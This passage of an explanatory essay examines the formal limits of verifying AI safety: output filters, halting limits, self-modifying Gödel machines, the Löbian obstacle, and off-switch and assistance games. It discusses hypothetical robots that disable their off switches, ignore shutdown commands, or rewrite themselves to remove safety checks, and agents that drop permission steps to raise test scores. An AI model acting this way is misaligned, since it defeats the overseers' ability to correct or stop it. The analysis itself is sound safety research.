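| Input length | Number of inputs | Time at a million checks per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | about 1 second |
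| 300 bits | about 2 × 10^90 | about 6 × 10^76 years |

Three hundred bits is about 37 characters of plain text, so checking every possible input is infeasible even for a model that takes only a single short sentence.

Melo and colleagues suggest a faster method for common kinds of network. The possible inputs divide into regions, and within each region the network is a linear function, so a checker could check each region instead of each input. This helps with small networks, but the number of regions can also grow very quickly as networks get larger.

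A computer with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states, so checking it exhaustively takes a much larger computer, and checking that one takes a larger one still. This answers the common objection to undecidability that real computers have finite memory, so nothing about them is strictly undecidable. Melo and colleagues therefore want systems small enough to check in practice, with something like 2^80 states rather than 2^1,000,000. Even 2^80 states would take a million machines about 38 years to check if each handled a billion states a second.

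### A filter on the output

Melo and colleagues prefer to run the judge on each output the model produces, rather than check inputs in advance. The system returns the output if the judge approves it, and otherwise returns a default output that the judge does approve. For example, if a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat produced 1.3, which is not a probability, the system would replace it with 1.

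The proof takes two lines, since the final output is acceptable in either case. It works for any model that always finishes, even if nobody understands the model. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) draws a similar contrast for AI agents. A mechanism can be built to enforce a clearly stated rule, but analysing arbitrary rules in advance is undecidable. If the language for writing rules is rich enough, no algorithm can determine for every rule whether it would ever block anything. An operator could therefore install a rule that never blocks anything, and no general test is guaranteed to detect it.

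The filter ensures only that the judge approves of the output. Building the judge would still require solving everything difficult about writing down human welfare, and Melo and colleagues assume a judge without supplying one. They also assume that every input has at least one acceptable output, but even doing nothing won't always be acceptable.

The judge must also run quickly. Großmann cites Ball and colleagues (2026), who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also found settings in which filtering the outputs is computationally intractable. A perfect judge could therefore exist as a mathematical function and still be too slow to use. According to Melo and colleagues, the closest thing in practice is Constitutional Classifiers, which detects and blocks potentially harmful outputs. Its judges are trained models,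 so nobody has proved that their verdicts are right.

The filter is also hard to reconcile with the principle that Melo and colleagues start from. They object to imposing alignment afterwards on an arbitrary model, but their filter can be attached to any model that halts, however it was trained. The model would run just as well without the filter, which makes the filter an external safety measure. Someone could also reverse the filter's purpose, as with the single line of code in Vanderelst and Winfield's robots. Melo and colleagues point out that altering a model's outputs in the same way can produce a provably misaligned system.

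### Agents that run in a loop

An AI agent acts repeatedly, using the observed result of each action as its next input. If a judge approves any single dose of a painkiller up to one gram, an agent could give one gram every hour, or 24 grams in a day, with every dose approved. A judge that sees the whole history could reject further doses after the first few, but its input would grow with every step, and so would the number of cases that a proof has to cover. It would also need an environment model to predict how the patient's body handles the drug between doses.

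Melo and colleagues are mainly concerned that a loop may never end. A language model writes one fragment of text at a time until it produces a marker that ends the text. It may never produce that marker, so engineers set a maximum length. But an agent that calls the model repeatedly may still run forever. They therefore require every system to reach, within a manageable number of steps, a final state that it cannot leave, and they compare this requirement to mortality in living things. Either a counter for the whole system or an internal parameter that eventually reduces the model to trivial outputs would be enough. They suggest about 32 final states, so that human specialists could examine each one.

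They also propose a version based on incentives, in which the agent's utility is

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a cost that rises with running time t until it exceeds every possible reward. They compare an agent without such a cost to the enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which keeps fetching water until the house floods. But the formula only makes continuing unattractive, so it stops an agent only if the agent maximises U accurately and can switch itself off. A counter that halts the program works regardless of what the agent wants.

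According to Melo and colleagues, ensuring that a system halts also makes its alignment decidable. That is true if its running time has a fixed limit, but a guarantee that it will eventually stop isn't enough. Take any program T, and write a new program that receives a number n and runs T for n steps. If T has stopped by then, the new program gives a harmful output, and otherwise it gives a harmless one. The new program finishes for every n, but it gives a harmful output for some n exactly when T halts. A general test for harm would therefore solve the halting problem, even if it only had to handle programs that always finish. A fixed limit avoids this because a system that can take only a million steps in total can read only a limited amount of input, which leaves finitely many cases.

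A time limit on the check but not on the machine creates a different gap. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes a "slow copy" of a program, which wastes a set number of steps and then does exactly what the original does. A check that covers only those steps can catch the original and miss the copy. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that safety over a finite period can be checked efficiently for any agent, and calls this a "decidable island". Such a check would not detect an agent that becomes dangerous one step after the period ends.

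A machine that does shut down within the period can't use this gap, but its earlier actions can still have effects. It may have sent instructions to a person or copied a program to another computer, and shutting down the machine doesn't stop the person or the program.

Melo and colleagues say that a guarantee of halting makes it decidable whether a system is aligned, but does not make the system aligned. They describe their article as a restatement of established theorems with no experiments, and plan to apply the method to language models.

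### One finite system, or all of them

In a 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues. He accepts that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed finite system is safe, but argues that an AGI needs a guarantee for all finite configurations because it may change itself into any of them.

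He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in the standard language of logic, whether the statement is true in all finite structures. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as the squares of a grid and the relation "next to". The proof again uses halting. For any program T, one can write a statement that describes a complete run of T as a grid, with a row for each step and a last row in which T stops. Some finite grid fits the description exactly when T halts. An algorithm can check whether a given grid fits, but an algorithm that could always determine whether no grid of any size fits would solve the halting problem.

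This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that finiteness alone makes safety checkable, but it doesn't refute the plan of building only systems that come with proofs. Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, rules out only a single algorithm that decides every case. Some statements about infinitely many finite systems have short proofs. For example, the argument about the lift also works for a building with any number of lifts, each with its own controller.

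Gumbau Mezquita also uses Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. By this theorem, any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms an algorithm can list, has some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. He argues that reasoning about an AGI requires arithmetic, and that the chosen system therefore cannot prove some true statements about safety. This implies that some safe machines may lack a proof of safety, but not that all of them do. People regularly prove facts about programs that do arithmetic.

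### What a verifier can do without

Gumbau Mezquita combines these results into a trilemma. A verifier is sound if it never certifies an unsafe system, complete if it certifies every safe one, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. He argues that no verifier for a sufficiently expressive AGI can be all three.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that even for one fixed finite system, the worst cases are PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Chess illustrates the difficulty. A best move always exists because the number of positions is finite, but there are about 10^44 of them, too many to search. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-hard problems have no tractable solution, though no one has proved it. Gumbau Mezquita infers from this belief that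 some cases need exponential time, but the belief doesn't rule out methods that are too slow to be tractable yet faster than exponential.

Any two of the three properties are possible together, and what matters is which one a designer gives up.

| Property given up | An example of such a verifier |
|---|---|
| Soundness | One that approves everything. It is fast and never rejects a safe system. |
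| Tractability | One that searches every state of a finite system. It is always right but may take longer than the age of the universe. |
| Completeness | One that accepts a system only with a valid proof attached. It is fast and never approves an unsafe system, but it turns away safe ones that have no proof or whose proofs are too long. |

A guarantee of human welfare requires a verifier that is sound and that people can run. Completeness is much less important, because someone who wants to build one safe AGI needs only one design that passes, and loses little if the verifier rejects a million other safe designs.

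Gumbau Mezquita describes this option himself, calling it "proof-carrying code". As with Bringsjord and colleagues' robots, the AGI may act only when it has a proof that the action is safe, and a simple program checks the proof. It therefore can't take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that safety and generality "cannot be jointly maximised", but a designer doesn't have to maximise either. A system could be general enough to be very useful and still act only when it has a proof. Nobody has built such a system, but the trilemma doesn't show that it is impossible.

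### How hard the decidable cases are

Worst-case results matter more for large neural networks than for hand-written programs, because training doesn't structure a network to make proofs about it easier. Großmann collects results on how hard various kinds of system are to check.

| What someone wants to check | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| A simple property of a network made of ReLU units, a common building block | NP-complete |
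| Whether a finite system meets a specification about its behaviour over time | PSPACE-complete |
| A simple property of a transformer, the design behind large language models, with a simplified form of attention | EXPSPACE-complete |

For an NP-complete problem, a proposed answer is easy to check, but every known method of finding one can take exponential time. For a network, the answer might be an input that leads to a forbidden output. An EXPSPACE-complete problem can need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the system.

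Großmann also cites Agarwal (2026), who found that deciding whether a system satisfies an alignment property for all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, in which information passes through the layers once, and undecidable for systems that can run any program. Agarwal also showed that a finite number of observations can't generally certify such a property when the range of inputs is unlimited.

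Another of his sources, *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), states that verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete, even with some tolerance for error. This makes it the complement of an NP-complete problem. One bad input is enough to show that a policy is unsafe, but showing that it is safe means ruling out every bad input. Yao's broader claims are much less convincing, including the claim that making AI safe through machine learning is logically impossible. Yao argues that people use machine learning because they can't write down every rule, but that teaching a rule safely would take examples for every context, which can't be produced without complete knowledge of the rule. This assumes that a learner has to see every kind of case, but networks often recognise cats in photographs unlike any in their training data. Yao's argument shows only that such generalisation isn't guaranteed.

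Yao also argues that safe policies occupy zero volume in the space of all policies. This would be a problem for someone who picked policies at random, but a designer who builds a policy from proved parts doesn't do that. Similarly, whole numbers occupy zero length on the number line, but anyone can write one down.

Großmann writes that these are worst-case results and don't imply that every restricted system or alignment property is hard to verify. He allows that people may solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions, so "neither solvable" in his title overstates his argument. But he doubts that any general procedure could certify alignment across open-ended conditions of use. Designers could still choose an architecture because it is easy to check, but this offers little to anyone who has already trained a large network for other purposes and now wants a proof about it.

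## Guarantees that must survive self-modification

The proof about the lift stops applying when a technician loads new software or when the controller writes and runs its own replacement. A controller that could rewrite itself to save electricity might remove the door check, because reading the sensor uses power.

Designers could include the rewriting process in the system description, S, and prove that it never produces an unsafe program. Or they could require each version to prove something about the next before handing over control. Either way, the system becomes part of what the proof is about. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that agents in traditional models never have to reason about their own parts.

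### Rewriting only after a proof

The best-known design in which each version proves something about the next is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003). Its initial software has two parts. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the software, the environment and the machine's utility function. For example, an axiom might specify that the total reward increases by 3 whenever two particular bits of memory, which only outside inputs can change, are both 1.

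The proof searcher generates candidate programs together with attempted proofs about them. It looks for a proof of this statement:

utility of switching to the candidate now > utility of keeping the current program

When it finds one, the machine runs the candidate, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility. It may be easy to prove, for instance, that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the change.

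A machine that keeps its current program continues to search, so the utility of keeping that program already reflects any better candidate the machine would find later. Schmidhuber infers that each rewrite is globally optimal, meaning that making it now is better than waiting for an alternative. The utility of switching also reflects everything the new program will do, including its own later rewrites, so a harmless-looking first change that led to a disastrous fifth one would have a low utility.

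Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the theorem holds only if they are true. A consistent set of axioms can include a false claim, such as that a poisonous drug is harmless, and the machine could then use that claim to prove that a terrible rewrite is an improvement.

### A protected goal need not be a good one

The theorem holds for any formally specified utility function. Suppose a hospital gives a Gödel machine the goal of discharging as many patients as possible each week. If the machine could prove that discharging patients before they recover would raise the number, it would rewrite itself to do so. It would reject a rewrite that added health checks if the checks slowed discharges.

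The machine can also change its goal, but only after proving that the new goal is better by the standard of the old one. It would start to value patients' health only if doing so led to more discharges. The rule that would protect a good goal therefore also makes a bad one hard to correct.

Even a utility function that measured welfare perfectly wouldn't guarantee the welfare condition, W. The machine compares expected utilities, so it could accept a rewrite that kills one patient and benefits many others. The designers could instead give a utility of 1 to every future in which W always holds and 0 to every other future. The machine would then adopt rewrites that made W more likely to hold, but these might only raise the probability from 50% to 60%.

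The requirement of proof is not permanent either. Schmidhuber writes that the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, in an environment where it gets the most reward by endlessly repeating one action that activates its pleasure centre. He calls such environments uninteresting, but they matter for safety because the machine would no longer check later changes to its code.

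*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raises a different objection. A proof about a goal in the outside world depends on assumed probabilities, both for what the machine will observe and for whether its memory is reliable. According to the book, these assumptions are arbitrary, so the proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations. The book is right about the assumptions, but a proof still protects against mistakes in reasoning from them. Schmidhuber himself thinks a realistic version of the machine would have to prove statements that hold only with a certain probability, because all hardware makes errors.

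### Approving a successor that reasons the same way

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, modelled agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. They called these agents "tiling" because the pattern repeats from one generation to the next. The simplest version of their model runs into a problem they named the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

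Suppose a machine gives a patient painkillers, and it may take an action only if it can prove in a theory T that the action is safe. T is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference that includes basic arithmetic. The machine has designed a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. It can't list the successor's future doses, because they will depend on measurements that nobody has taken yet. To approve the successor, it would have to reason as follows:

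1. The successor gives a dose only if it has found a proof in T that the dose is safe. The first machine can establish this by reading the successor's program.
2. If T proves that a dose is safe, then the dose is safe.
3. Every dose that the successor gives is therefore safe.

The first machine may rely only on what it can prove in T, so it has to prove step 2 in T. Löb's theorem rules out such a proof in every case where the proof would help. For any statement φ, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T also proves φ. So T can prove "if T proves that a 5 mg dose is safe, then it is safe" only if T already proves that a 5 mg dose is safe. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that no proof system can establish its own reliability on a question it can't already settle. The first machine would have to prove in advance that every dose the successor might give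 is safe, which is the work it designed the successor to do.

If T proved "if T proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ, it would prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T would then also prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence L that means "if T proves L, then φ". The proof assumes that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".

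1. Suppose T proves L. T can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves L. Combining the two, T proves φ.
2. So if T proves L, then T proves φ, and by the assumption φ is true. This establishes "if T proves L, then φ", which is L itself.
3. T can carry out this reasoning, so T proves L.
4. By step 1, T proves φ.

A person who believes T's axioms can accept the whole argument for the successor, and the successor may be safe, but the first machine can't prove that the successor is safe. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe agents that, for this reason, can't justify even obviously safe rewrites.

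The obstacle doesn't arise if the successor's safety depends on something simpler than its reasoning. If the successor's program limits every dose to 5 mg, and T proves that this patient can safely take up to 5 mg, the first machine can approve the successor just by reading its code. But a Gödel machine that keeps its proof searcher depends on its later reasoning. Even Schmidhuber's example of a faster subroutine seems to face the obstacle if the subroutine belongs to the proof searcher. Finding proofs sooner helps only if the rewrites they support are improvements, and the machine can't prove in general that its axioms are reliable about this.

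### Weaker successors, and tasks put off forever

One way around the obstacle is to give each machine a stronger theory than its successor. Call the weakest theory T₀. T₁ adds that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds that whatever T₁ proves is true, and so on. A machine that reasons in T₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉. After ten handovers, the current machine reasons in T₀ and can't approve another machine with the same theory. The last machine may still be much faster than the first, and the missing axioms may never matter for calculating a dose. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ allows a thousand handovers, but the sequence still ends at T₀.

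Something similar is possible without adding axioms. According to *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory) can prove that any finite selection of its own axioms is consistent. Consistency is enough when a finite calculation can check the claim. A theory that can do the calculation will prove the correct result, so it would contradict itself if it also proved a wrong one. A machine using ZFC could therefore trust such results from a successor that uses a finite selection of the axioms strong enough to do the calculations, though the successor's theory would again be weaker.

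Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to construct an infinite sequence of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes both.

An endless chain of trust can go wrong in another way, which Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. Suppose a machine has to press a button at some point, but can do so on any day. Each morning it either presses the button or leaves the task to the next day's version, whose reasoning it can trust. Today's version can argue that tomorrow's will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. Since the button gets pressed in both cases, today's version concludes that it can safely wait. Every later version can use the same argument, and none of them ever presses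 the button. A deadline would solve the problem in this example, because the last version before it would have to act.

The 2013 paper on rational agency suggests letting the successor think but not act. In the painkiller example, the successor would work out the doses while the first machine kept control of the pump. If the successor supplied a proof for each dose, the first machine could check the steps itself and wouldn't have to trust the successor or T's proofs in general. In a machine that rewrites itself, this would mean protecting part of the code from any change, and that part could never improve.

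### Degrees of belief instead of proof

Löb's theorem is about strict proof. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong noted that the obstacle it creates doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. As Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) explain in *Understanding Trust*, he didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties from one version to the next.

Also in 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues proved that a system can have nearly accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. Under their condition, called probabilistic reflection, if the system gives a statement a probability strictly between a and b, it must be certain that the probability lies between a and b. Consider the sentence "The system gives this sentence a probability below 1." If the system gave it 0.9, it would be certain that the sentence was true and should have given it 1. So the probability must be 1, which makes the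 sentence false. The system can't detect this mistake because its beliefs about its own probabilities are accurate only to within an arbitrarily small margin. The theorem shows that probabilities meeting this condition exist, but doesn't provide a program that computes them.

The 2016 paper "Logical Induction", by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a program that gives probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't settled yet, such as whether a distant digit of pi is 7, and revises them over time. Its defining property is that no efficiently computable betting strategy can win unlimited money against these probabilities while risking only a limited amount. It follows that, over time, the program gives a probability approaching 1 to the claim that its theory will produce no contradiction within any specified number of steps. It also learns to trust its own later judgements to some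 extent. But these results hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, so a machine that has to approve a successor today has no guarantee about its current probabilities. The program is also far too slow for practical use.

Demski and colleagues take up the question that Armstrong left open and sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility preserve their properties. They consider several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before making its observations.

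*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) keeps formal logic but weakens what an agent believes about itself. Its agents never believe contradictions, but they can believe a statement without believing that they believe it, so the proof of Löb's theorem fails at its first step. This may describe people better than the usual logics do. But a machine that acts on proofs in a theory with arithmetic can check those proofs, and changing its logic of belief doesn't change what the theory can prove about itself.

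With probabilistic guarantees, small risks also add up over many generations. The total chance of losing the goal over an endless series of handovers would stay within 1% only if the chance at each handover shrank quickly, for example by starting at 0.5% and halving each time. Each version would then have to check its successor more reliably than its predecessor had checked it.

### A general test for safe changes

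In the second part of his preprint, Gumbau Mezquita asks whether any algorithm could predict whether a safe system will stay safe when it modifies itself. He gives every program a number and represents self-modification as a function, Φ, that takes the current program's number and returns the number of its replacement. A single algorithm must compute Φ for every program.

He assumes that the replacement's behaviour depends only on the current program's behaviour, that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never produces output counts as unsafe and stays unsafe. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether Φ leaves its status as safe or unsafe unchanged. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which applies to any property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. Keeping the same status depends only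 on behaviour, and the silent program keeps its status while the program that becomes unsafe doesn't.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the next version of a system known to be safe will also be safe, and that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can receive lasting certification.

His own example shows that the first conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. In the example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and each rewrite leaves it unable to answer any input except possibly 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe when rewritten, so if we know that a system is safe, we also know that it won't stay safe. The theorem holds in this example only because no algorithm can tell which programs are safe to begin with.

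For some kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can determine for every safe program whether it will stay safe. Suppose that after each rewrite, a program's answer for any number n is its old answer for n + 1, and that a program is safe if its answer for 0 is even. A safe program then stays safe after one rewrite only if its old answer for 1 is also even. Some programs give an answer for 1 only if another program halts, and no algorithm can determine in general whether a program halts.

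But the same example contradicts the second conclusion. A program that doubles its input answers 0, 2, 4 to the inputs 0, 1, 2. After one rewrite it answers 2, 4, 6, and after another it answers 4, 6, 8. Its behaviour keeps changing forever, but its answers are always even, so we can prove that it will always stay safe.

Gumbau Mezquita also calls a system "narrow" once its behaviour has stopped changing, and concludes that only narrow AI can have lasting certification. This is an unusual use of the word, since a language model with fixed weights would count as narrow even though it can translate, write programs and answer medical questions.

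### Keeping the checker in place

Suppose a system accepts a replacement only if it comes with a proof in T that the replacement is safe and leaves the proof checker unchanged. If the first program is safe, and T proves only true statements about programs, then every later program is safe too, by induction. The system doesn't need a test that works for all possible rewrites. Since it never replaces a safe program with an unsafe one, Gumbau Mezquita's theorem doesn't apply to it.

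Gumbau Mezquita accepts that designers can avoid his theorem by restricting the permitted changes, though the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement. But he thinks that requiring a proof before the system runs its new version only stops it from acting without a certificate while it waits to be checked. He objects that there is still no general guarantee that the check will be correct. That would be a serious problem if the check had to settle every case, but a proof checker doesn't have to. It approves an unsafe program only if T is wrong about that program, the safety condition is badly written, or the checker is faulty.

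He also argues that only another AGI could supervise an AGI, so each supervisor would need its own supervisor. But a supervisor that only checks proofs can be much simpler than the system that finds them. Schmidhuber's machine builds its proofs with a few instructions that can add only valid steps, so checking a proof is trivial however hard it was to find.

Like any verifier that demands a proof, the system rejects even safe changes if they lack one. A neural network retrained on better data may be safer than the original, but the system has to keep the original if nobody can prove that. Most improvements to present AI systems come from training, so the rule would block most of them.

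Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here, because the designers assume that T is reliable and the system never has to prove it. The designers could allow a faster checker if there is a proof that it accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one. Löb's theorem would become an obstacle if the system itself had to prove that all its future versions will be safe, since this depends on whether T's later proofs can be trusted.

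### Choosing changes by test

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a 2025 paper from the Japanese company Sakana AI, describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code to get better at programming tasks. The system is partly named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it selects its changes by testing them. The agent has given itself better tools for viewing and editing files, a step that validates its patches, and a record of earlier attempts and why they failed. It also learned to generate several solutions and choose the best. The system keeps a growing archive of agents that later ones can build on.

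A rule that required proof would probably have blocked all these changes. Nobody knows how to prove that a record of failed attempts will help an agent built around a language model, though researchers can test whether it does by running the agent with and without the record and comparing the scores.

Passing tests is much weaker evidence of safety than a proof. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series of programs in which version t behaves correctly on every input from 0 to t and wrongly on every larger one. If testers try only the inputs from 0 to t on version t, every version passes all its tests even though it is unsafe. He doesn't claim that such programs are likely to arise by accident. A verifier that could read their code would find the fault easily, because each version contains an explicit instruction to behave wrongly on inputs above t.

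Tests of programming skill also don't measure the other things people care about. An agent that stopped asking for permission before deleting files might finish more tasks and score higher, and a system that selected only for that score would keep the change.

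## Agents that defer because they are unsure what benefits people

If an agent is given a precisely defined score to maximise, it gains little by asking for permission, since people may say no. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants to give machines a reason to ask by leaving them uncertain about their goal. He calls such machines "provably beneficial".

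*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists the proposal's three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. At first it is uncertain what those preferences are. Human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Designers therefore don't have to write down what people want, but they must accept that welfare consists in people getting what they want.

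*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalized the idea as what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the human knows how that payoff depends on what happens. The robot starts with a probability for each possibility and revises these probabilities as it observes the human. It tries to satisfy the human's desires without adopting them as its own. For example, if it learns that someone likes coffee in the morning, it should make her coffee.

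According to Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, machines that solve this formal problem are "guaranteed to be beneficial to us". The article calls machines beneficial to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve our objectives. By that definition, a machine that maximises the expected human payoff is bound to be beneficial, even if some of its actions turn out badly. The definition does not settle whether the machine would let people correct it, which needs a separate proof.

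### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a minimal version of this problem. A robot is considering one action and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

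Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw out a pile of old papers. It thinks there is a 0.8 probability that throwing them out is worth +10 to the owner, and a 0.2 probability that the papers matter and throwing them out is worth −20.

- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for an owner who knows the value is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

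Waiting is best for the robot because the owner stops it exactly when it would do damage, and the robot's payoff is the owner's payoff.

The main theorem generalises the example. Let U be the action's value to the human, and suppose the human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is then the smaller of two numbers:

- the probability that U is positive, times its average value in those cases
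- the probability that U is negative, times the average loss in those cases

In the example these are 8 and 4, so the gain is 4. Neither number can be negative, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. If the robot gives some probability to both cases, waiting is strictly better.

The theorem depends on the human's decision carrying information about the robot's plan. If the human decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 2, and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a shutdown decided this way to a lightning strike, from which the robot learns nothing about whether its plan was good.

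### People who make mistakes

Suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.2 × 20 × p = 8 − 12p. This is more than the 4 the robot gets by acting without waiting only if p is below one third. That threshold depends on how confident the robot is that the action is good.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for an owner who never errs | Waiting is better if the owner errs less often than |
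|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | waiting is never better |

If a robot is certain that an action is worth +10 to its owner, waiting for the owner's approval gains nothing even when the owner always decides correctly, and it lowers the expected value when the owner might wrongly stop the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. They also think robots are sometimes right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

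For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive a formula for the gain from waiting:

gain = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s is the average rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and c is the probability that the human overrides the robot's best guess. If people tend to allow better actions more often, greater uncertainty therefore gives the robot a stronger incentive to wait. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, in a later version of the game, a robot with no uncertainty will disable its switch if the human is imperfectly rational. A robot with some uncertainty may still disable it.

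Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off, in which an overly uncertain robot keeps deferring and becomes too inefficient to be useful.

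The game also assumes that asking does not lower the payoff. If asking the owner about the papers lowered it by more than 4, say because she was asleep, the robot would throw the papers out without asking. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, report that Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results depend on this assumption.

For the robot to defer, the human's decision must also be its only source of information. Suppose the owner errs 10% of the time, so waiting is worth 6.8. If the robot could instead disable its switch, read the papers and then decide correctly, that would be worth 8, so it would disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) counts having no other source of information as a third condition for deference, besides well-calibrated uncertainty and a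 sufficiently rational human.

### One wrong sign

People most need an off switch when the programmers have made a mistake. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that such a mistake can remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 to half of people and −50 to the other half. The robot doesn't know which kind of person it is serving, but the person can give it orders. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it adds 52 instead of subtracting it.

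| Person | True value of the risky action | Value according to the faulty robot | Value of the safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the risky action | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hates the risky action | −50 | 54 | 1 |

The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders. It is still uncertain about the person, but no answer could change its choice, because it values the risky action at either 2 or 54, and both are more than 1. A shutdown command doesn't help, because the robot values shutting down at 0. The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of cases and lowers the average by 2.5. No other case is worth more than 2, so the average is negative however the person behaves.

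The earlier theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes the robot has the right probabilities for what the person wants. A robot with the wrong reward function draws the wrong conclusions from what people do, and more observation may not correct them. Carey expects similar failures if the robot starts with a wrong probability or weights future rewards wrongly.

He then considers a robot whose code makes it obey every shutdown command, whatever it calculates. The person can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. This strategy is worth 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot will avoid the place where the command works if it can take another route.

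Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes even properly working robots shut themselves down, so they do nothing useful. Another fix gives the robot, on shutdown, the reward it would have expected from carrying on. The robot then leaves the button alone if disabling it would slightly reduce its expected reward, but disables it if doing so would slightly increase that reward, for example because it can use the button's parts for something else.

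Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, and that the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove it. He thinks this is feasible within assistance games. But if the robot could run without the module, the module would be an external safety measure.

### Answers to Carey's objection

Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell argued in 2017 that robots shouldn't aim for perfect obedience, because people make mistakes and a robot with a good model of what they want can serve them better by sometimes departing from their orders. Everitt and colleagues describe the resulting debate as being about whether ignoring a shutdown command is "a feature" or "a bug". It is a feature only if the robot's model is right, but the robot makes the same calculation either way and can't always tell whether its model is right.

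Milli and colleagues also proposed a test for bad models. The robot follows human suggestions for a fixed number of steps, then checks whether its model would have predicted them. If not, it defers from then on. In a repeated version of Carey's game, this could catch the sign error, because the faulty model predicts that everyone will choose the risky action. Carey's counterexample is a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. Its predictions seem perfect to it, so it passes the test. If the good action is shutting down, the robot may ignore shutdown commands forever.

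Russell's broader answer is to give at least a small probability to every logically possible human preference, so that enough evidence can always change the robot's beliefs about what people want. This would help if the designers' only mistake was leaving out people's actual preferences. But Carey points out that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so designers would need approximations that are free of serious errors. Including a wide range of possible preferences also doesn't help a robot that misidentifies its own actions.

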